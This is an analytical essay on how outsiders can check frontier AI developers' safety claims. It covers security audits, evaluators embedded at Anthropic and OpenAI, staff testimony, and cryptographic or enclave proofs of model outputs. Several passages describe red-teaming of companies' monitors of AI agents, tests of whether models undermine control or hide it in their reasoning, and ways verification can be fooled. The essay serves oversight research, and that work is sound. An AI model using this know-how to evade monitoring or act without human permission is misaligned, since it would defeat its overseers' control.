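Developers could answer many of these questions by publishing more about their defences, but some details would help attackers. For example, if Anthropic published the rate of outgoing data that triggers an alarm, a thief could copy the weights just below that rate. But if Anthropic published nothing, outsiders would have to take its word that the alarm exists.

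Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that principle, a developer that needs to hide its defences has poor ones. The argument works better for encryption, where a developer can replace a key in seconds, than for the layout of a data centre, the names of the staff who can reach the weights or the habits of the people watching the alarms. A developer can't change those quickly, and an attacker would need months to learn them if they were kept secret.

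Some of the conflict disappears with time. Hacktron published a detailed account after OpenAI had repaired the flaws, so other security researchers can judge how hard the break-in was. Cathedral has not named the suppliers whose software it exploited, for security reasons. This protects any other customers who are still exposed, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic missed an obvious flaw or an obscure one. Cathedral could name the suppliers once every customer has had time to install the repairs.

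Secrecy also suits a developer with something to hide, because there is always a respectable reason to withhold security details, which is not true of a test of its model's honesty.

### A common standard, a cleared auditor and a published grade

Outsiders can rely on an auditor they trust to inspect a developer's defences for them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and firms hired to attack their systems. They suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or a redacted version.

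British banks already work under a similar arrangement. In the Bank of England's CBEST programme, accredited testers imitate real attackers against a bank's live systems. The bank and its regulators see the results, while the public gets only general lessons that don't name any bank. AI developers' customers would also need a grade for each named company.

The public part of such a report could give:

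- the highest RAND level at which the developer passed
- whether the audit covered every copy of the weights, including those on research computers and with cloud suppliers
- how many people attacked, for how long, and whether they reached the weights
- who did the work and when the grade expires.

The auditor would keep the network layout, the alarm settings and any unrepaired flaws confidential. The published facts would be of little help to a thief, except that a low grade would show which developer was easiest to steal from. The auditor could reduce that danger by giving a developer a few months to improve before publication. Publishing only good grades wouldn't work, because there are so few developers that readers could guess which ones had scored badly.

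All the developers would have to use the same standard, or the grades would be no more comparable than the ISO certificates. RAND's levels are a reasonable start, but an auditor needs specific requirements for each one. The new SL5 standard provides some for the top level, which is well above what any of the four companies claims to have reached. Requirements for SL3 and SL4 would be more useful for comparing developers now.

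Finding the auditors would be harder. To judge whether a company could withstand a foreign intelligence agency, an auditor needs to know how such agencies work, and much of that knowledge is classified. Government agencies have it, but Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to show its defences to an administration it is fighting in court, and foreign customers might distrust a grade given only by Americans. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 together could also assess security together. Any such team would become a target because it would know the weaknesses of several developers, which is a good reason to let auditors read sensitive documents only on the developers' premises.

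The grades would also need to expire quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A developer that opened a data centre or connected a new supplier's software to its systems would need a new check of whatever had changed. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to tell its auditor when it connected the sales and personnel tools that let Cathedral in.

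## Evaluators and employees with inside knowledge

Developers keep much of the evidence about their safety practices confidential, but they can let outsiders inspect it on their premises. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to such inspections in autumn 2026. Several employees also spoke publicly about what they had seen inside the two companies. Evaluators and employees know things that no scorecard or product test could reveal. But the company controls much of what they can see or repeat, and most of them know one company far better than its rivals.

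### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they can give. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular AI system | Much of what the company says | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum |
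| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the whole company | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Nothing that would let the company hide a serious problem | Not yet feasible |

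Brundage and colleagues called for research and early trials to make the top two levels possible. Until that work succeeds, anyone auditing an AI developer has to assume that the company has not gone to great lengths to deceive them.

METR's 2025 review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic shows how much an auditor may have to take on trust. The non-public evidence METR used came from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic supplied all of it, so METR could have missed a problem if Anthropic had left out the document describing it.

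A deeper audit finds more faults, so a developer that accepts one can look worse than its rival, just as it can by disclosing more of its incidents. Outsiders should therefore compare audit findings only when the auditors had similar access.

### The promises of September 2026

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, in a passage quoted by SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

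*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. The promise is weaker evidence about OpenAI than it would have been a few months earlier. A rival had already made the offer, and details of the attack on Hugging Face had just alarmed the public, so even a careless company would have found it awkward to refuse.

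Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because a company could keep it by giving one evaluator a narrow task for a few weeks.

### What each evaluator may see and publish

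Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI named four embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models as they run).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
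|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Six staff with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can redact sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the company's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
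| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
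| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers who work inside the company | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own staff |

METR has as many people at Anthropic as Apollo has at OpenAI, but METR's staff have more freedom. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR.

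OpenAI decides whether to grant any extra access Transluce requests, and it approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to publish what it asked for, whether OpenAI agreed and how any refusal affected its conclusions. This rule is useful because it creates a public record when a company refuses awkward requests.

Inside access also creates a security risk, because each evaluator that has it is one more organisation for thieves to target. Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

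METR may set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run and limits the two organisations agreed. Apollo will test four statements: that training did not encourage models to undermine control, that demanding tests did not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their written reasoning would reveal any attempt. Each is specific enough for Apollo to find it false, which makes the exercise more informative than a general review of OpenAI's safety.

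OpenAI had already published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible when the evaluator has found a flaw that criminals could use. It is harder to justify when the finding is about poor decisions, since publication would not help anyone exploit them.

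**Payment.** Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR took no money from Anthropic for the long assessment it published in November, though it used Anthropic's models for free. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it depends much less on money from the companies it evaluates than Gujarat's pollution auditors did.

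Mowshowitz sees Goodfire as closer to a contractor because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence. Outsiders should still treat Goodfire's work more as help with safety than as a check on OpenAI.

Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI's evaluators also write their own reports, but they have to leave out more than trade secrets. If Transluce discovered something alarming about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the agreement would prevent it from publishing that result. The full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the executives would see it.

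The same evaluator can also work under different agreements with the same company. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested it through the interface that outside programmers use and reviewed some information from the company. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version for the system card. METR was also working on the November assessment, whose conclusions it alone controlled. Readers who see METR's name on a finding therefore need to check which agreement covered it.

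**Ending the arrangement.** OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lasts four months and its agreement with Transluce six weeks, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. SE Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. Bank supervisors get their power from the law, so a bank can't dismiss them after an unwelcome report.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

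Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also complained that none of them could read Slack, where staff message one another. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the company must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

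OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad's description may be accurate, but deep access to a few things is different from what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and an evaluator at the start of a project has no obvious reason to understate its access. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has plausibly met its commitment under the accord but not Altman's pledge. That seems right for the November 2026 agreements. OpenAI could still keep the pledge later, since the first agreements came only nine weeks after Altman's promise.

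### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the most detailed inside assessment of the autumn, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models improve much faster has less time to test each one, and because the models may eventually do most of the work of building their successors.

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work began before Amodei promised employee-like access. METR received scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive permission to try those models itself, as Brinsa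 noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate of improvement compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
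| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and how to treat the difficulty of the tests, so the wider range better reflects how uncertain METR's estimate is. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models are.

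METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. In informal polls, staff had said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who prepares ten experiments in a day may still have to wait weeks for the results. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, added that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the gains may not carry over to more complex work.

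Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, forecasts, and details of what might slow the company down. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

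Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is partly a safety argument, since Anthropic also thinks the industry is moving too quickly. But it would justify hiding almost anything about how the company does research, and it also protects Anthropic's lead.

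METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important conclusions depended on it. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the full report. People with legal authority and no competing product could then judge whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

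Even a subpoena of the report would not reveal how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped a planned check of this partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to see how developers allocate computing power, and this figure would have been more useful for comparing developers' safety than the speed of Anthropic's research. A company that devotes an unusually large share to safety has a good reason to let someone confirm it. Anthropic's decision is therefore mild evidence that its share was not unusually large, though the company may have been worried about what competitors could infer.

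### Public and private wording

Anthropic had already said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely to be too high than too low. It also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

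The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't a lie, but it presented as settled a question the company privately considered open. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

METR reviewed this part of the risk report separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in her own post, writing that, based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's framework, the company appeared to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

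These findings are compatible, because a developer sets an early-warning threshold below the point where it expects serious danger. But an early warning is useful only if people learn of it, and readers of the public report in August would have thought that the threshold had not been reached.

Only someone who had both versions could have noticed the difference in wording. The episode suggests that Anthropic was less than candid about its own risks but willing to let others examine them. No evaluator appears to have published a similar comparison of what OpenAI or Google DeepMind writes in public and in private, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's public wording was worse than theirs.

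### How independent METR is

SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any power it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

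METR partly addressed this concern in its November assessment. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of the company's February risk report and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the breadth and framing of its questions. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published this.

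SE Gyges makes a stronger case about staffing and power. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is roughly half a year of one person's work, for a company whose models change every few months. The embedded team has six people, but it depends on Anthropic's continued goodwill. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Such pressure can make an evaluator's reassuring findings weaker evidence and its critical findings stronger evidence. Suppose an evaluator with no concern about losing access would call the risk low in 90% of cases where it is low and 20% of cases where it is high. Its reassuring verdicts would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of low risk, and its critical verdicts a ratio of 8 in favour of high risk. If concern about access made the evaluator more lenient, those percentages might rise to 95% and 40%. The ratio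 would then fall to about 2.4 for reassuring verdicts and rise to 12 for critical ones.

By this reasoning, outsiders should give more weight to METR's finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold than to METR's finding that the risk was low. They should discount the second finding somewhat but not ignore it.

The think tank Brookings raised a different difficulty in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026). An evaluator may see a great deal and still publish little that the public can judge. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. METR, for example, had more access than it expected for its assessment, but another team could not repeat its analysis from the published version.

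Evaluators have begun to address this by reporting their working conditions in a standard form. Transluce will describe its pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. If every evaluator reported its conditions in the same format, readers could at least compare how much each developer had allowed.

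### What employees can add

Employees see things that a visiting evaluator may not know to ask about, such as a manager dismissing a warning in conversation or a team deciding not to run a test. Von Arx told NPR that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Interviews are especially useful for judging release decisions, because the written record may leave out who disagreed and how hard they were pressed to agree.

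On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

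Either account could be true. A developer that takes security seriously has to punish people who mishandle secrets, even if they meant well, but the same rules can also be a pretext for silencing critics. To tell which is true, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, whether METR had permission to receive it, and how OpenAI had treated staff in other departments who broke the same rules. METR knows what it received, so it could settle part of the dispute if OpenAI released it from any duty of confidentiality.

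The dismissals may reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI acted properly. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who read the news in October would have good reason to be careful when talking to an embedded evaluator in December.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken memories, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's accurate warning out of the report if no document supports it. Apollo may then disclose that the company declined to confirm something.

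Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Because he gave up a valuable job, his resignation is strong evidence that he is sincere, but it is weaker evidence that he is right, since sincere people at the same company disagree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

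Coxon criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, so his statement bears mainly on whether they are safe enough rather than which is safer. He knew Anthropic as an employee and OpenAI mostly from the outside, so his criticism of Anthropic deserves more weight.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left around the same time and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson would be well placed to describe any gap between what staff knew and what the company published, but outsiders can't check a claim as general as "broken." An example of a test result that managers softened or left out would be far more useful.

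Current and former employees both have reasons to be biased. Current employees may own shares that would lose value if the public lost confidence in the company, and they may fear dismissal. Former employees may resent their old managers or work for a competitor. Departures can also skew what outsiders hear from current staff. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. If many follow his advice, those who remain will describe the companies more favourably, even if the companies have not changed.

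Counting protest resignations would be as misleading as counting incidents. Suppose Company A employs 300 people on safety, Company B employs 60, and 1% of each group publicly resigns in protest each year. A would have three resignations a year and B about one every 20 months, which would make A look worse for having hired more people who care about safety.

People who have worked at two developers can compare them more directly. But they would be describing different periods, and many would have left one company because they preferred the other. Their accounts would be most convincing if several people who had moved in opposite directions agreed on a detail, such as which company let its safety staff delay a release.

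### Comparing companies from the inside

METR studied the speed of research at Anthropic and is studying misbehaviour during a training run at OpenAI. Apollo is looking for models that undermine control, and Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's tests. Even combined, these findings couldn't show which company handles dangerous capabilities more safely, because the studies don't measure the same thing at both companies.

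METR has come closest to running the same test on two companies, by attacking the systems they use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic, and METR published the results in March. A METR employee and someone from Redwood Research also ran a three-week exercise at OpenAI, and METR published those results in October. Both exercises found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, though METR has not confirmed this, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny.

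Even this pair of exercises can't support a ranking. Two people attacked OpenAI's system and only one attacked Anthropic's. The reports came half a year apart, and the attackers' AI tools improved in that time. At Anthropic, METR examined only some of the monitoring and security systems. If METR had found more weaknesses at OpenAI, any of these differences could explain why.

METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

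METR had better material for a comparison than any other evaluator has described, but chose not to publish one. It "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It also sometimes left out unflattering statements that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. Each company could withdraw at any point before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have told the public. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these choices, but stands by its conclusions.

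This caution is understandable, because a company that expected to come last would have withdrawn, and METR would have learned nothing about it. Under the voluntary arrangement, METR could make a credible statement about the industry's risk but had to leave out which companies contributed most to it. A regulator that required all four companies to take part could make that omission unnecessary.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It could ask every company to let the same team make 100 planted attempts to get past the company's internal monitoring, using the same methods in the same month. If one company's monitors caught 90 and another's caught 80, two equally good systems would differ by at least that much only about 5% of the time. The companies would not have to reveal how their monitors work or what their models can do, and customers could compare one part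 of the developers' safety without relying on any developer's own account.

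## Cryptographic and hardware proofs

Readers of METR's report on Anthropic have to trust METR, which had to trust the records Anthropic gave it. A rival company or a foreign government may trust neither. Cryptographers and chip designers have built tools that would let such a sceptic check a narrow fact, such as whether a particular model got a particular score, without seeing the model.

### Three tools

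**Commitments.** A developer can commit to a file's contents without revealing them by publishing the file's hash, the kind of short fingerprint Anthropic used for software flaws it couldn't yet describe. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so when the developer later reveals the file, anyone can recompute the hash to check that it's the original. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash either, unless the contents are predictable. If a developer committed to the sentence "our release threshold is 5%", a rival could hash that sentence with every number from 0 to 100 until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it.

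A commitment lets outsiders detect whether a developer later changed its claim, but a developer can still commit to several claims in advance and reveal only the one that suits it. In April, for example, Anthropic could have committed to ten sets of release criteria for Mythos and later revealed only the set that Fable 5 met. To prevent this, developers would have to record every commitment in a public log and eventually open them all.

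**Attested hardware.** Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner can't read. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside it and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. An outsider checks that the signature is valid and that the hash matches the published program's. If both checks pass, the outsider knows what code ran, as long as the key is still secret and nobody has tampered with the chip.

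Tampering is a serious concern because the developer or its cloud supplier has physical control of the machine. Nvidia says the protections on its H100 AI chip don't cover "sophisticated physical attacks", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that attested hardware merely moves trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** show that someone did a calculation correctly while hiding some of its inputs, such as a model's weights. The prover represents the calculation as polynomials, commits to them, and reveals their values at random points. An error anywhere in the calculation produces a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the point is chosen at random from about 2 billion, a false calculation passes less than once in 2 million tries.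 Real systems make the odds far smaller. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts them at about 1 in 10³¹ for a system that proves the output of open-weight models.

The prover has to calculate the random points from a hash of its own commitments, so it can't pick convenient ones. This also lets anyone check the proof later without contacting the prover. To hide the weights, the prover also mixes random numbers into the values it reveals.

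### Checking a score from start to finish

Suppose Company A says its new model helps with fewer weapons requests than Company B's, and B doesn't believe it. An evaluator has 1,000 test requests. The companies could settle the matter with the method that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built and tried out:

1. The evaluator writes a program to score the answers, and both companies inspect it. The evaluator keeps the requests secret so that neither company can train its model on them, and publishes a hash of the requests and the program.
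2. A publishes a hash of its model, together with the filters that customers will get.
3. An enclave starts on a cloud company's machine, and the chip signs a statement of what software the enclave contains. A and the evaluator check the statement, then send in the model and the test, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test, and A's model helps with 12 of the 1,000 requests. The chip signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score of 1.2%. The statement goes into a public log.
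5. A releases the model and serves it from enclaves too. B sends it a prompt as an ordinary customer and gets back a reply with a signed statement containing the model's hash. B looks for that hash in the log. If it is there, the reply came from the model that scored 1.2%.

If the hash isn't in the log, A may have swapped the model or just updated it. B can't tell which, but the old score no longer applies either way, because changing a single weight changes the hash. A would have to repeat the test after every update.

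B can then run the same test on its own model. If B's model helps with 15 requests, the gap of three requests in 1,000 could easily be due to chance, even though both scores are genuine.

B has also checked only the replies that B received. A could give someone else an unfiltered copy of the model, as Anthropic did with its contractors, and B's statements would all still be valid.

| Party | What it can now check or prevent | What it must still trust |
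|---|---|---|
| Company A | The evaluator can't copy its weights | The chip maker and the enclave's software |
| Evaluator | A can't read the test requests | The chip maker and the enclave's software |
| Company B | The score is genuine and belongs to the model that answered B | The chip maker's keys, the physical security of the machines, and the evaluator's choice of requests |
| Foreign government | The same as Company B | The same as Company B, and that no hostile government has the chip maker's keys |

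Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the score more believable but puts the model at greater risk, since a breach of any one enclave could leak the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an AI chip without an enclave. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the enclave. They expect that AI chips with enclaves could reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

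They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Their method can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but B should insist that A serve the exact version that took the test. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's account of a May meeting on verification, says that current enclaves are typically impractical for the largest models.

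### What FlashProve adds

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave in this example, so B would no longer have to trust a chip maker. Until recently, the proof would have taken far too much computation. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model.

On November 2, Anthropic and researchers from several other institutions released FlashProve, free software for proving which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a company commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

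The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One H100 can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds without an AI chip.

| System | Largest model in its tests | Cost compared with running the model normally | Hides the weights? |
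|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (2025) | 8 billion weights | About 48 times | Yes, if the enclave is secure |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights | 72 to 94 times | Yes |

The overhead figures are only roughly comparable because each team measured normal running differently. Sable isn't suitable for models whose weights must stay secret, because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal them.

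At these rates, a company could feasibly prove A's whole test. A thousand requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about two and a half hours. But FlashProve's proofs are designed for a verifier who has the prompt and the reply, so B would see the test requests, and the evaluator would need new ones for the next model.

Proving every reply would be far too expensive, but a company could afford to prove a random sample. FlashProve creates its proofs after the model has answered, so outsiders could ask for proofs of replies chosen at random. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to the cost of running the model. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

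That calculation assumes that an honest company can always produce the proof. AI chips normally use rounded decimals, so the result can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers. According to Solberg, this version's preferred next token differed from the ordinary model's in 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. A dishonest company could therefore blame a missing proof on rounding.

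A company could avoid the problem by serving customers the whole-number version, as Sable requires, but this makes the model slightly worse. One model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. FlashProve instead checks only one token per proof by default, with an optional mode that checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models usually make between likely words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Solberg built a competing system and so has a reason to stress these limits, but others can check them in FlashProve's public code.

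Song proposes proving the ordinary version by checking random pieces of the calculation and allowing for rounding. But with the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

A proof system with sound mathematics can also fail because of errors in its software. In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a false proof that passed Google's checker because of flaws in the code, which Google has since repaired. FlashProve's developers used a proof-checking language to verify the main properties of their protocol, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise a match between the paper, the verified protocol and the running code. A rival would need its own experts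 to compare them.

FlashProve is some evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety, because the company publicly promised a prototype and delivered one that competitors can use for free. But Anthropic has only demonstrated the system on Meta's model, and customers still can't use it to check that a reply came from a particular version of Claude. Even a developer that is careless about safety might adopt the technology, because developers also want to know whether an insider or a hacker has tampered with their models.

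### Agreements between developers or states

Anthropic's commitments to delay development depend on evidence about its rivals that it expects it will often lack. Proofs could supply some of that evidence. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic also hopes regulators could use them to enforce limits on the pace of AI development, by confirming that chips are serving customers and not training a new model.

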